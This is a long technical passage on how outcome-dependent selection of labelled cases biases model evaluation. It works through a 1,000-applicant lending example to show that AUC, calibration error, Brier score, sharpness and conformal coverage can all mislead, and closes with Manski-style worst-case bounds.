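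Doctors ordered only 15% fewer tests, so fewer labels would be lost than under full compliance with the alert, and any drop in the AUROC would presumably be smaller too. Randomisation should also help with monitoring, because the comparison arm still produces results for the kind of patient whose tests the alert discourages.

### Range restriction

Psychologists study the downward error under the name range restriction. An employer gives applicants a test, hires the high scorers and later measures how well the test predicts performance at work. Only the people hired have any performance to measure, and their scores are all fairly high, so the correlation between test and performance, which psychologists call the test's validity, is weaker than it would be among all applicants. Le and Schmidt (2006) trace the observation to Karl Pearson in 1903 and the best-known corrections to the psychologist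 Robert Thorndike in 1949.

Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, distinguish two forms. Restriction is direct when the employer selects on the test under study, and indirect when it selects on something else related to the test or to performance, such as an overall score that combines the test with an interview. In the direct case, Thorndike's correction is:

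ρ = (S/s) × r / √(1 + r² × (S²/s² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among those selected, s is the standard deviation of their test scores, S is the standard deviation among all applicants, and ρ is the estimated correlation among all applicants. If a test has bell-shaped scores and a true correlation of 0.50 with performance, hiring the top half shrinks the standard deviation by about 40% and lowers the correlation among those hired to 0.33. Putting 0.33 and the two standard deviations into the formula gives back 0.50. Indirect restriction usually lowers the correlation less. If the employer instead hires the top half on a second measure, and the test, the second measure and performance all correlate at 0.50 with one another, the observed correlation between the test and performance is 0.41.

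In 1943 the US Army Air Forces checked the effect with an experiment that few employers could run. It normally screened aircrew applicants with a written examination and then a battery of aptitude tests, but for the experiment it recruited about 1,300 men for pilot training regardless of their scores (DuBois, 1947, *The Classification Program*). The experiment was meant partly to test the assumptions behind the statistical corrections and partly to persuade laymen, who were expected to find real failures more convincing than calculated ones.

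Of the 520 men who failed the written examination, 45 graduated as pilots, compared with 211 of the 751 who passed. Each aptitude test's validity among all the men could then be compared with its validity among those who passed, the group that would ordinarily have been admitted. The validity of a general information test was 0.46 in the full group and 0.35 among those who passed. For the Army's general classification test, it fell from 0.31 to 0.17. A rudder control test had a validity of 0.40 in both groups. Scores on that test were only weakly related to scores on the written examination, so screening on the examination barely narrowed their range.

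DuBois also reports an exception, in which aptitude scores predicted flying results about as well for West Point cadets as for ordinary trainees, even though the cadets had higher average scores. A correlation weakens when scores vary less, and a group can have a higher average score without being much more uniform.

Range restriction is a particular problem when comparing a new model with the method that chose the labelled cases. Kragh and Karstoft (2021), in *Embryo selection with artificial intelligence*, simulate this comparison for fertility clinics, which learn whether an embryo leads to pregnancy only if they transfer it. Their simulation has 1,000 embryos, 400 of which would succeed, and two scoring methods, each with an AUC of 0.76. The clinic transfers every embryo with a method 1 score above 0.5.

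On the transferred embryos, method 1 has an AUC of 0.59, while method 2 has an AUC of 0.74 if its scores are only weakly correlated with those of method 1. Embryos that method 1 scored low were rejected, so its AUC depends on how well it separates the remaining high-scoring ones, which is harder. Method 2's scores still span nearly their full range. As the correlation between the methods rises to 0.95, method 2's AUC falls to 0.61.

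If method 1 is the embryologist and method 2 is the AI, the AI appears to beat the embryologist even when they are equally good. Kragh and Karstoft list 13 studies of AI for embryos, many of which compare the software with embryologists on past transfers without mentioning this bias. Some claim a statistically significant advantage for the software. Comparisons on past transfers can't establish that those models are better than embryologists, although they may still be better.

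The same simulation shows that selection can raise one observed score while lowering another. Method 1's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.59, but its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, rose from 0.68 to 0.74. F1 rose because a larger share of the transferred embryos succeed, and a higher success rate increases precision.

Personnel researchers now also disagree about the size of the correction. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, a manuscript from 2021, accepts that range restriction makes observed validities too low but argues that researchers have systematically overcorrected. The right correction also depends on how the selection worked. Pfaffel and colleagues treat both forms of range restriction as selection on recorded features, which is reasonable when an entrance examination alone decides admission, but much less so when loan officers or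 doctors act on information they don't record. Schubert and colleagues, for instance, found that their heart models did far better among tested patients than among untested ones, the opposite of what we would expect from range restriction.

The standard correction for range restriction can move a correlation further from its value in the full population, as it does for the lender. The standard deviation of the lender's predictions is 0.258 among labelled cases and 0.287 among all applicants, so a psychologist might well diagnose range restriction. The correlation between prediction and repayment is 0.55 among labelled cases and 0.43 among all 1,000 applicants, but Thorndike's formula raises the 0.55 to 0.59.

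## Why a model trained on selected labels looks well calibrated

On the labelled cases in the 1,000-applicant example, the model's predictions exactly match the repayment rates, which are 0.9 and 0.4 in the two bands of group A and 0.2 in group B. This is expected, because fitting a model largely consists of matching its predictions to the rates in the labelled data.

Corbin and colleagues say in their discussion that a model fitted to labels selected by outcome might look well calibrated while over- or underestimating risk. They kept the model fixed in their simulation, so they did not test this case, but it follows from how models are trained.

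### Calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces a calibration plot to one number. An analyst sorts the cases into bins by prediction, for instance ten bins of width 0.1, and finds the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the share of positive outcomes. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share positive in bin b − average prediction in bin b|

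*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses expected calibration error as its main measure. It applies the measure to a network's confidence in its chosen answer, whereas the version here uses the predicted probability of repayment. The result depends on how predictions are binned, because overestimates and underestimates in the same bin cancel. Partly for that reason, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which studies language models used as judges, relies mainly on the Brier score and log loss.

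The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and a model that always predicts 0.5 scores 0.25. As *A Personalized Predictive Model That Jointly Optimizes Discrimination and Calibration* points out, the score mixes ranking ability with calibration, so a miscalibrated model that separates cases well can beat a better calibrated one. For a group of cases with prediction q and a positive rate of p, the expected score is:

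p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is the unpredictability that remains even with the right probability, and the second is the penalty for a wrong one.

Among the labelled cases, the second term is zero in every row. The Brier scores are 0.09 for the upper band, 0.24 for the lower band and 0.16 for group B, giving an overall score of 0.152. In the whole population, group B's true rate is 0.6, so its score is 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.40, and the overall score is 0.189. Only group B contributes to the true ECE. It makes up 15% of applicants and has a gap of 0.40, so the true ECE is 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.06.

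The table compares the trained model with a correct one that differs only in predicting 0.6 for group B.

| Model | ECE, labelled cases | ECE, whole population | Brier score, labelled cases | Brier score, whole population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model (0.2 for group B) | 0 | 0.060 | 0.152 | 0.189 |
| Correct model (0.6 for group B) | 0.014 | 0 | 0.158 | 0.165 |

A lender choosing between these models on its own records would pick the wrong one by either measure. This can happen even though the Brier score is proper. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, call a measure "proper" if, in expectation, no incorrect model can beat the correct one. That guarantee applies within a single population, and the correct probability for the labelled members of group B is 0.2.

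Wrong predictions account for 0.024 of the 0.037 difference between the trained model's two Brier scores. The other 0.013 arises because group B's outcomes are hard to predict and group B makes up a much larger share of all applicants than of the labelled ones.

### Why training produces the match

Only the second term of the Brier score formula depends on the prediction q, so an algorithm that minimises squared loss moves q towards the recorded rate p, where that term is smallest. Log loss, the cross-entropy loss in the earlier counterexample, is also smallest at q = p. Its average for the group is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), and the slope of this average with respect to q is zero at q = p.

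In group B the recorded rate is 0.2. Predicting 0.2 for the 30 labelled members gives a squared loss of 0.16 and a log loss of 0.50. Predicting the true rate of 0.6 gives higher losses, 0.32 and 0.84, so training would move a model that started at 0.6 toward 0.2.

A model flexible enough to fit every combination of features therefore approaches P(Y = 1 | x, S = 1), the rate among labelled cases. A model that matches this rate is calibrated on those cases. If several kinds of applicant all receive a prediction of 0.4, each kind has a repayment rate of 0.4 among its labelled cases, and so does the combined group.

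Schubert and colleagues built a simulation that separates this problem from ordinary estimation error. Each patient has a signal x between 0 and 1 that represents what an electrocardiogram shows. Higher values mean that one form of the disease is more likely. A second form does not affect x, but it often causes other signs that prompt doctors to test. The researchers calculated the exact risk among tested patients at each x and used that as the prediction instead of fitting a model to data, so its calibration error among tested patients is zero.

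The model's predictions can still be far off for untested patients. Under their most selective testing rule, with 70% of disease in the invisible form and x assumed to be spread evenly over its range, the calculated risk at x = 0, where the electrocardiogram looks safest, is 75% among tested patients and 14% among untested ones. At x = 1, it is 56% in both groups. The model's predictions are exactly right for the tested patients but rank the untested ones in the wrong order.

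Logistic regression is less flexible, but it gives a similar guarantee for averages. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) derives the equations that the fitted model must satisfy. There is one for each feature:

Σ xᵢ × (yᵢ − pᵢ) = 0

The sum runs over the training cases, yᵢ is the recorded outcome and pᵢ is the fitted probability. The intercept acts as a feature equal to 1 for everyone, so its equation makes the average prediction equal the average recorded outcome. A group indicator equals 1 for members of group B and 0 for everyone else, so its equation includes only the group's 30 labelled members, whose predictions must add up to 6, the number who repaid. If the lender added income as a feature, predictions would vary within group B, but they would still average 0.2 over those 30 people.

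This result depends on how the model is fitted. *The Balance Property* (2026) proves that the averages match for a family of regression models, provided the analyst uses maximum likelihood and the "canonical link", which for yes-or-no outcomes is the logistic curve. The match generally fails with other curves, and a penalty on large coefficients also breaks it. In the example, a penalty on group B's coefficient would pull the group's prediction up from 0.2 towards that of the lower band. The model would then look slightly miscalibrated on the labelled cases but, by accident, be slightly nearer the truth.

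### Held-out cases and recalibration

The usual safeguard is to train on some of the labelled cases and test on the rest. This catches overfitting, where a model fits the noise in its training data and makes predictions that are too extreme. In image classification, for example, Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer network was much more confident than its accuracy justified, while an older 5-layer network was close to calibrated.

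But the held-out applicants got their labels the same way as the training applicants. In a large file with the example's proportions, about 20% of the held-out members of group B would have repaid, which matches the prediction. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, call the comparison of average risk with the event rate irrelevant when the test data come from the training population, because the two will match.

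De-Arteaga and colleagues found a failure of this type that a held-out set did not reveal, although it affected the model's ranking rather than its calibration. They used records from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where staff decide which calls to investigate, and altered the records so that calls unlikely to be investigated had known negative outcomes. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on only the investigated calls. The poor ranking appeared only when the test set also included calls that staff would confidently have screened out. Because some outcomes were invented, the experiment shows that a held-out set can fail to reveal the problem, but not how often this happens.

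Recalibration adjusts a model's predictions after training. Temperature scaling converts each probability to its logit (the logarithm of the odds), divides the logit by a single number T, and converts the result back to a probability. Isotonic regression replaces the predictions with the non-decreasing step function that best fits the outcomes. Guo and colleagues state that these methods assume the training, validation and test data share one distribution. A lender violates this assumption if it recalibrates on accepted applicants and then scores all applicants.

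*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of its predictions can lower the expected loss. The trained model in the example is already perfectly calibrated on the labelled cases, so temperature scaling (which gives T = 1) and isotonic regression both leave its three predictions unchanged.

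Recalibrating the correct model makes it worse. Its predictions are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and the recorded rates for those three rows are 40%, 20% and 90%. Isotonic regression can't assign a lower value to a higher prediction because, as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains, it assumes that calibration maps do not decrease. It therefore pools the lower band with group B. Of the 380 labelled applicants in the pool, 146 repaid, so it predicts 0.384 for both groups. The ECE on labelled cases falls from 0.014 to 0, while the true ECE rises from 0 to 0.038. At a threshold of 0.5, the lender would now reject all of group B. Temperature scaling would do much less harm here, with T at about 1.02 and group B's prediction at 0.598, because its single parameter can adjust only slightly to the error in one small group.

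Weighting the labelled cases to match the population's mix does not help either, because the method assumes that the outcome has the same probability given the features in both populations, as *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* notes. Counting group B's 30 labelled members as 150 leaves the ECE at 0 and raises the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.153, still far below 0.189.

The same problem affects newer methods. In *Expectation Consistency Loss*, Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) prove that calibration can survive a change in the mix of features as long as, among cases with the same prediction, the average true probability is the same in both populations. Their method tries to enforce this condition without labels from the target population, by training an extra component on the labelled source data to estimate the true probability of each outcome. If selection is related to the outcome, that component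 would estimate the rate among labelled cases, so the method would start from 0.2 for group B.

### How far selection can move calibration

In advertising, researchers can measure calibration on both sides of a selection step. In *Lost in the Funnel*, Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied a Microsoft advertising system in which a model predicts whether an ad is relevant to a search. Several filters then remove ads before an auction decides which ones appear. The labels are relevance judgments, not clicks, so the researchers could obtain them even for ads that nobody saw.

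In two regions, the model's ECE was 0.016 and 0.019 at the stage where it produced its scores, but 0.078 and 0.081 among the ads that passed the later filters. These ads were relevant about 7 to 8 percentage points less often than predicted. Nearly all of that gap arose among ads with similar scores, which means the filters used information related to relevance that the score did not contain.

Somani and colleagues also show that a score calibrated before selection stays calibrated afterwards if and only if, among cases with the same score, selection is uncorrelated with the outcome. In their numerical example, 1,000 candidates have a score of 0.10 and 100 of them are positive. A selector keeps 200, of which 40 are positive, a rate of 0.20. The lender's mistake is this example in reverse. A model trained on the 200 survivors would predict 0.20, which matches their rate exactly but is twice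 the rate among all 1,000 candidates.

In an experiment on public advertising data, one model's predictions determined which 10% of cases were kept. The ECE of a second model's scores was about 0.006 under random selection, 0.009 when the selecting model used the same features as the second model, and 0.069 when it had features that the second model lacked. On a dataset of short videos, hidden information raised the ECE only to 0.012, from 0.009 under random selection, so it does not always seriously harm calibration.

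They fitted isotonic regression to about 500,000 labelled ads that had passed the filters, which cut the ECE before the auction to 0.031 and 0.023. This worked because the auction uses scores only for ads that pass the filters. A lender scores every applicant but has labels only for those it approved, so the same procedure would calibrate the scores to the wrong population.

### Calibration within groups

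An analyst who worries about group B might check its calibration separately. Among the 30 labelled members, the predicted and recorded rates are both 20%, so the model looks well calibrated for the group. Allowing for the small sample doesn't help much, because a 95% confidence interval for the recorded rate runs from roughly 10% to 37%, well below the true 60%.

Passing this test is normal for a well-fitted model. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, prove that ordinary loss minimisation tends to produce calibration within groups without anyone asking for it. For squared loss, they show that a group's calibration gap is at most:

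2 × √(excess loss / group's share of the population)

The excess loss is how much the model's loss exceeds that of the best possible prediction from the features and the group together. On the labelled cases the lender's excess loss is zero, so every group must be calibrated. In the whole population the excess loss is 0.024 and group B's share is 0.15, so group B's calibration gap can be at most 0.8, and it is actually 0.4. The theorem holds in both populations, but the lender can compute the excess loss only on the labelled cases.

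Correcting a model after a group check can make its true calibration worse. Suppose an earlier version of the model had no group indicator and treated group B as part of the lower band, predicting 0.384 for everyone in the two rows. A check by group would show that only 20% of group B's labelled members repaid. The obvious fix is to add the indicator, which lowers the group's prediction to 0.2. The true error of that prediction then grows from 0.216 to 0.40, and the model's true ECE rises from 0.038 to 0.06.

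Multicalibration extends the check to many overlapping groups, and *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves that it can carry over to a new population in which only the mix of features has changed. This guarantee doesn't cover selection that depends on the outcome. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends it to changes in the relationship between features and outcomes, but the groups must then depend on outcomes as well as features, and must capture how common each combination of features and outcome is in the new population relative to the old one. To meet that requirement, the lender would have to know that its labels cover 6 of the 90 members of group B who would repay and 24 of the 60 who would default.

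*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) shows that calibration can sometimes be estimated from incomplete labels. In one setting, the data are a sample of known positives and a sample of unlabelled cases. The estimator requires the overall share of positives, known or estimated beforehand, and assumes that the known positives are a random sample of all positives. The lender's known repayers are not a random sample of all repayers. Only 6 of the 596 are in group B, so even with the true repayment rate of 68%, the method would estimate about 7 group B repayers per 1,000 applicants. The model predicts 30 and the true number is 90, so the model would appear to overestimate repayment in group B when it in fact badly underestimates it.

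### When calibration does give a warning

Checking calibration on labelled cases can reveal a problem when the model was developed on different cases. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for coronary artery disease that was developed on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres and tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The disease was more common among the Innsbruck patients (44%) than among the development patients (31%), yet the model overestimated risk in Innsbruck. Its predictions were also too extreme. Refitting the model to the Innsbruck patients improved its calibration.

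This kind of mismatch can have many causes. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* advises researchers to expect some miscalibration whenever a model is applied to new data, and more when the populations differ more. Researchers also can't tell from the mismatch whether the model or the labels are wrong. If the lender bought the correct model from another company, the lender's records would show a gap of 0.40 in group B, and refitting the model to those records would replace the right prediction with the wrong one.

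A model that is too simple for the labelled cases can also look miscalibrated. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with one feature, x. Negative cases are spread evenly from −3 to 1 and positive cases from −1 to 3, in equal numbers. The true probability of a positive outcome is therefore 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can only produce a smooth curve, so its calibration plot departs visibly from the diagonal. A more flexible model would correct this poor fit to the labelled cases, but any error caused by selection would remain.

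Changing the selection rule is more informative, provided the new rule selects people whom the old one excluded. Suppose the lender receives another 1,000 applications of the same kind and approves all of group A and a random half of group B. About 45 of the 75 borrowers in group B repay, while the model predicts 15. The ECE on labelled cases rises from 0 to 0.032, and a plot for group B alone shows the full gap of 0.40. Approving more members of group B by the old criteria would probably reveal much less, since the new borrowers would resemble the earlier ones.

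Once the lender uses the model, however, it lends only to the upper band of group A, where the prediction is correct, so the expected gap between prediction and repayment on its new loans is zero.

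## Why sharpness does not register missing labels

Sharpness is the only one of the four measures whose true score the lender can calculate, because the calculation uses only the predictions, and the lender has one for each of the 1,000 applicants. Since the calculation doesn't use outcomes, the lender can't learn anything from sharpness about the 120 that are missing.

### Sharp forecasts and calibrated ones

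Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, argued that forecasters should make their predictions as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. They wanted a second criterion because a calibrated model can be of little use. In their simulation, a forecaster who always issued the long-run distribution and one who knew the true distribution in every round both passed a standard calibration check. They differed only in the variance of their forecasts, which was 1 for the informed forecaster and 2 for the other.

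Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) describe calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the outcomes, and sharpness as "a property of the forecasts only". Their main application was wind speed at a wind farm in the US Pacific Northwest, where instruments record the wind regardless of the forecast, so a forecaster can check calibration on every forecast before comparing sharpness. A lender can check calibration only on the applicants it accepted.

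Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, proposed the average predicted variance as a score. If a model gives a yes-or-no outcome a probability f, the predicted variance is f(1 − f), so the score for n cases is:

sharpness = (1/n) × Σ fᵢ(1 − fᵢ)

The variance is 0.25 at f = 0.5 and falls to zero at f = 0 and f = 1. (Kuleshov and colleagues write that it is "maximized at 0 or 1", evidently a slip for "minimized".)

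### A score that contains no outcomes

In the 1,000-applicant example, the predicted variances are 0.09 for group A's upper band, 0.24 for its lower band and 0.16 for group B. They average 0.152 over the labelled cases and 0.153 over all applicants. The model's mean squared error (the Brier score from the previous section) is also 0.152 over the labelled cases, but 0.189 over all applicants.

The two figures agree on the labelled cases because f(1 − f) is the squared error to expect when the prediction is right. If the true rate is p, the expected squared error is:

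f(1 − f) + (p − f)(1 − 2f)

In group B the second term is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Group B makes up 15% of applicants, so the term adds 0.036 to the overall error, which is the whole difference between 0.153 and 0.189. Calculating the term requires p, which isn't used to calculate sharpness. Sharpness is therefore 0.153 whether all 120 unlabelled applicants would have defaulted, giving a true error of 0.139, or all of them would have repaid, giving a true error of 0.211.

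Labels do affect sharpness indirectly, because they determine what the model learns, and here the selected labels made the model sharper. A correct model would predict 0.6 for group B, where the variance is 0.24, and its sharpness over all applicants would be 0.165. On the labelled cases, the trained model is calibrated and sharper than the correct one (0.152 against 0.155), so a lender that applied the rule of Gneiting and colleagues to its own records would choose the wrong model. The rule is still sound, because the trained model is not calibrated in the whole population and should not qualify.

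Sharpness can also change a great deal when the model is correct. In an earlier example, a lender accepted everyone with a 95% chance of repaying but only a random fifth of those with a 50% chance. Its model gave every applicant the correct probability, yet the model's sharpness is 0.081 on the labelled cases and 0.149 on all applicants. A lender that treated a change in sharpness as a warning would distrust this model but trust the incorrect one in the main example. In the lending simulation by Chien and colleagues, sharpness differed little between the training data and an unbiased sample, although they fitted a separate uncertainty model to each.

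### Uncertainty about the prediction itself

One might object that f(1 − f) is a poor measure of uncertainty because it assumes the predicted probability f is correct, and that a better method would also estimate how uncertain f itself is. Researchers call the randomness of the outcome "aleatoric" uncertainty and uncertainty about the model "epistemic" uncertainty. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, explain that the popular methods represent epistemic uncertainty as a spread of possible models.

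In the simplest case, an ensemble, an analyst trains several neural networks on the same data from different random starting points and measures how much their predictions differ. A Bayesian model starts with a probability distribution over its parameters and narrows it as data arrive, so many parameter values remain plausible where data are scarce. A Gaussian process does the same with a distribution over whole curves. It predicts well near its training cases, and its predictive variance grows with distance from them.

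For a yes-or-no outcome, the sharpness score doesn't reflect the spread among the networks' predictions. Suppose five networks predict 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 for group B. Their average prediction is 0.2 and the total variance is 0.16. Of that, 0.155 is the average of f(1 − f), where f is each network's prediction, and 0.005 is disagreement between the networks. Five networks that all predicted exactly 0.2 would also have a total variance of 0.16, so an analyst who wants to know about the disagreement has to report it separately.

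Reporting epistemic uncertainty can help when a whole region of features has no labels. If the lender had refused everyone in group B, a Bayesian analyst who began by treating every repayment rate in the group as equally likely would still have a 95% interval from 0.025 to 0.975. That interval is useless for lending decisions, but it contains the true rate of 0.60 and shows how little the lender knows about the group. The uncertainty isn't always high where labels are missing, though, because networks can make similar predictions far from their training data. Jiménez and colleagues cite work in which epistemic uncertainty collapsed as Bayesian networks got larger.

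With the 30 labels the lender actually has from group B, the same Bayesian analyst would report about 0.10 to 0.37, much like the interval in the previous section. The usual textbook formula gives:

0.2 ± 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 30), or about 0.06 to 0.34

Both intervals exclude 0.60, which is more than five standard errors from the estimate. With 3,000 labels selected in the same way, the textbook interval would shrink to between 0.19 and 0.21. These intervals account for random variation among people like the 30 who got loans, but not for how those 30 were selected. With no labels from group B, the lender would have had an interval that better reflected its uncertainty about the group.

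The lender could still see from an uncertainty estimate that it knows less about group B than about the rest. The standard error is 0.073 for group B, 0.026 for the lower band and 0.013 for the upper band. That might be a reason to look more closely at group B, but it doesn't show that the estimate of 0.2 is too low, because the standard error would be the same if 0.2 were correct.

Jiménez and colleagues argue that disagreement among the models in an ensemble measures variance but not bias, because models that all make the same mistake don't disagree about it. In their example, an ensemble of networks learns a curve that wiggles sharply at one end of its range, where there is almost no noise. The networks smooth over the wiggles, yet the estimated epistemic uncertainty there stays low. Regularization, which discourages complicated curves, causes the smoothing, and the networks compensate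 by overestimating the noise. Selection tied to the outcome can be harder to spot, because the model fits its labelled cases, leaving no unexplained error there to show up as noise.

### How often the intervals miss

Howe (2026) tested this in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* by simulating 2,000 cases with one feature and a continuous outcome, then hiding about half of the outcomes, mostly where the feature was high. An unrecorded factor also influenced which outcomes stayed visible, and Howe varied how strongly it correlated with the part of the outcome that the feature could not explain. Howe then checked whether 90% intervals contained the outcomes of new cases in the region where a label was least likely.

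When the correlation was zero, all the standard methods did well in this region, even though labels there were scarce. At a correlation of 0.6, the intervals from an ensemble of five networks, which had all converged on the same wrong curve, contained only 77.8% of outcomes, and at 0.9 they contained 64.4%. Gaussian processes and a method that randomly switches off parts of a network behaved much the same way.

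Their average error at a correlation of 0.9 was 0.44, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. An interval of the right width shifted by 0.44 would still contain roughly 77% of outcomes, so the intervals were probably also too narrow. Selection on the noise would explain this, because it leaves the labelled outcomes less scattered than the full set.

Howe also gave the ensemble each case's exact probability of being labelled and weighted the training data accordingly, but coverage fell to 43.1%. The weights give the most influence to the rare labelled cases in the neglected region, whose noise was the most unusual. A Heckman-style joint model of selection and outcome raised coverage to 88.9%, but it needed a recorded variable that affected selection and not the outcome. Without that variable, one version covered 40.3% and another 84.7%. The second version reached its higher coverage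 because its intervals were wide, and its predictions were still off by 0.58 on average.

Howe found a similar pattern after imposing a selection rule on real Californian house-price data. In the neglected regions, a Gaussian process had a smaller calibration error than the ensemble (0.114 against 0.201), but it widened its intervals everywhere. Where labels were plentiful, its 90% intervals contained 98% of outcomes. These figures show that the failure can be large, but not how large it usually is in lending or medicine, because Howe chose the selection rules and a correlation of 0.9 is extreme.

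### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible outcomes that is guaranteed to contain the true one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%, even if the underlying model is bad. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) explain in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* that this guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the labelled cases used to set the method up. Cases are exchangeable if shuffling their order would make no difference to the probabilities. When a lender has chosen between applicants, the unlabelled ones generally aren't exchangeable with the labelled ones, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

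*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a simple version for a yes-or-no outcome, in this case whether a patient dies. Each labelled case gets a score equal to 1 minus the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. The analyst finds a threshold with about 90% of these scores at or below it. For a new case, the set includes every outcome whose score would be at or below the threshold, so it can contain both outcomes, one or neither.

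If the lender does this with a new batch of 880 labelled applicants in the same proportions as before, the threshold is 0.6.

| Applicants | Score if repaid | Score if defaulted | Prediction set | Set is right, labelled cases | Set is right, whole population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, upper band | 0.1 | 0.9 | repay | 450 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
| Group A, lower band | 0.6 | 0.4 | repay or default | 350 of 350 | 350 of 350 |
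| Group B | 0.8 | 0.2 | default | 24 of 30 | 60 of 150 |
| All | | | | 93.6% | 86.0% |

The lender sees coverage of 93.6%, comfortably above its target, but true coverage is below 90%. In group B, the prediction sets contain the true outcome for only 40% of applicants.

Setting a separate threshold for each group is of limited help. At a 90% target, group B's set would contain both outcomes, so it would always be right but uninformative. At a 75% target, it would contain only default, which is again right 40% of the time. If group B had no labels, the rule in the hospital paper would put both outcomes in the set at any target. Like the Bayesian interval, the method is safe when there are no labels but can go wrong when there are a few unrepresentative ones.

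Tibshirani and colleagues extended the guarantee to populations with a different mix of features. They weighted each labelled case by how common its features are in the new population relative to the original one. They tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, averaging over 5,000 random splits of the data. Ordinary 90% intervals contained 90.2% of outcomes when the mix stayed the same and 82.2% when they changed it. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones.

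The weighted method requires that outcomes depend on features in the same way in both populations, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also states. For missing outcomes, this means that whether an outcome is recorded depends only on recorded features. *Multi-Source Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2024) adds the requirement that every kind of subject has some chance of having an outcome recorded. In the example, counting group B's 30 labelled applicants as 150 leaves the threshold at 0.6 and every prediction set unchanged. The lender would estimate its coverage at 92.0%, still well above the true 86.0%.

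Lee, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026) explain in *Distribution-free predictive inference with instrumental variables* which of these guarantees hold under each of the three kinds of missingness. Ordinary conformal prediction is valid when labels are missing completely at random. When selection depends on recorded features, the weighted version is valid if the analyst knows each case's chance of being labelled, and approximately valid if the analyst estimates it. They conclude that such a guarantee is essentially impossible without additional information when selection is related to the outcome, because the labelled and unlabelled outcomes can then differ in any way.

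## Why no measure computed from the labelled cases can settle the question

In the 1,000-applicant example, 84 of the 120 unlabelled applicants in group B would have repaid. Nothing in the lender's files depends on that number, so we can change it and see which of the lender's figures change too.

### Two worlds with identical records

Suppose that only 24 of the 120 refused applicants would have repaid, instead of 84. In this 24-world, the lender receives the same 1,000 applications, makes the same 880 loans and records the same 596 repayments and 284 defaults as in the original 84-world. It therefore trains the same model, with predictions of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, and every score it computes is the same.

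| Measure | Labelled cases, both worlds | All applicants, 84-world | All applicants, 24-world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.7% | 72.0% | 78.0% |
| AUC | 0.796 | 0.729 | 0.819 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.060 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.152 | 0.189 | 0.153 |
| Sharpness | 0.152 | 0.153 | 0.153 |

The observed AUC is too high in the 84-world and too low in the 24-world, so the lender doesn't even know which way to correct it. Taking a few points off to allow for selection would make the estimate worse in the 24-world, where group B repays at 20% whether labelled or not and the model's predictions are all correct.

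The better decision also differs between the two worlds. If the lender approved everyone in group B, its decisions would be correct for 75.0% of applicants in the 84-world, three percentage points more than the model's. In the 24-world they would be correct for 69.0%, nine points fewer than the model's. On the labelled cases, approving everyone in group B is slightly less accurate than the model in both worlds (75.7% against 77.7%).

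A larger file would not distinguish the 84-world from the 24-world, because a new applicant from group B has the same chance of adding each kind of record in both. In the 84-world, 60% of the group would repay and the lender accepts one in 15 of them, so 0.6 × 1/15 = 4% of the group become recorded repayments. The other 40% would default and the lender accepts 40% of them, so 16% of the group become recorded defaults. In the 24-world, 20% would repay and 80% would default, and the lender accepts a fifth of each, which again gives 4% and 16%. In both worlds, the remaining 80% have no label.

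With 100,000 applicants from group B, the lender would expect about 4,000 repayments, 16,000 defaults and 80,000 blanks in either world. Any statistic it computes from those records therefore has the same probability distribution in both worlds. A test that raised an alarm 95% of the time in the 84-world would also do so 95% of the time in the 24-world, where the model is correct.

### Worst-case bounds

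The records do exclude some possibilities. Six members of group B repaid and 24 defaulted, so between 6 and 126 of the 150 would repay, a rate between 4% and 84%. For any set of features x, the same reasoning gives:

P(S = 1 | x) × P(Y = 1 | x, S = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1 | x) ≤ P(S = 1 | x) × P(Y = 1 | x, S = 1) + P(S = 0 | x)

The lower limit is reached if every unlabelled applicant would default, and the upper limit if every one would repay. The limits differ by the unlabelled share, which is 0.8 in group B and zero in group A. Rambachan and colleagues trace this approach to the economist Charles Manski, who has written about selectively observed data since 1989.

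Performance measures have bounds too. If k of the 120 would repay, the model is right about 120 − k of them, because it rejects all 120. Its accuracy over all applicants is then (804 − k)/1,000, which lies between 68.4% and 80.4%. The AUC lies between 0.669 and 0.855 and the ECE between 0 and 0.096, while precision is 90% for every value of k.

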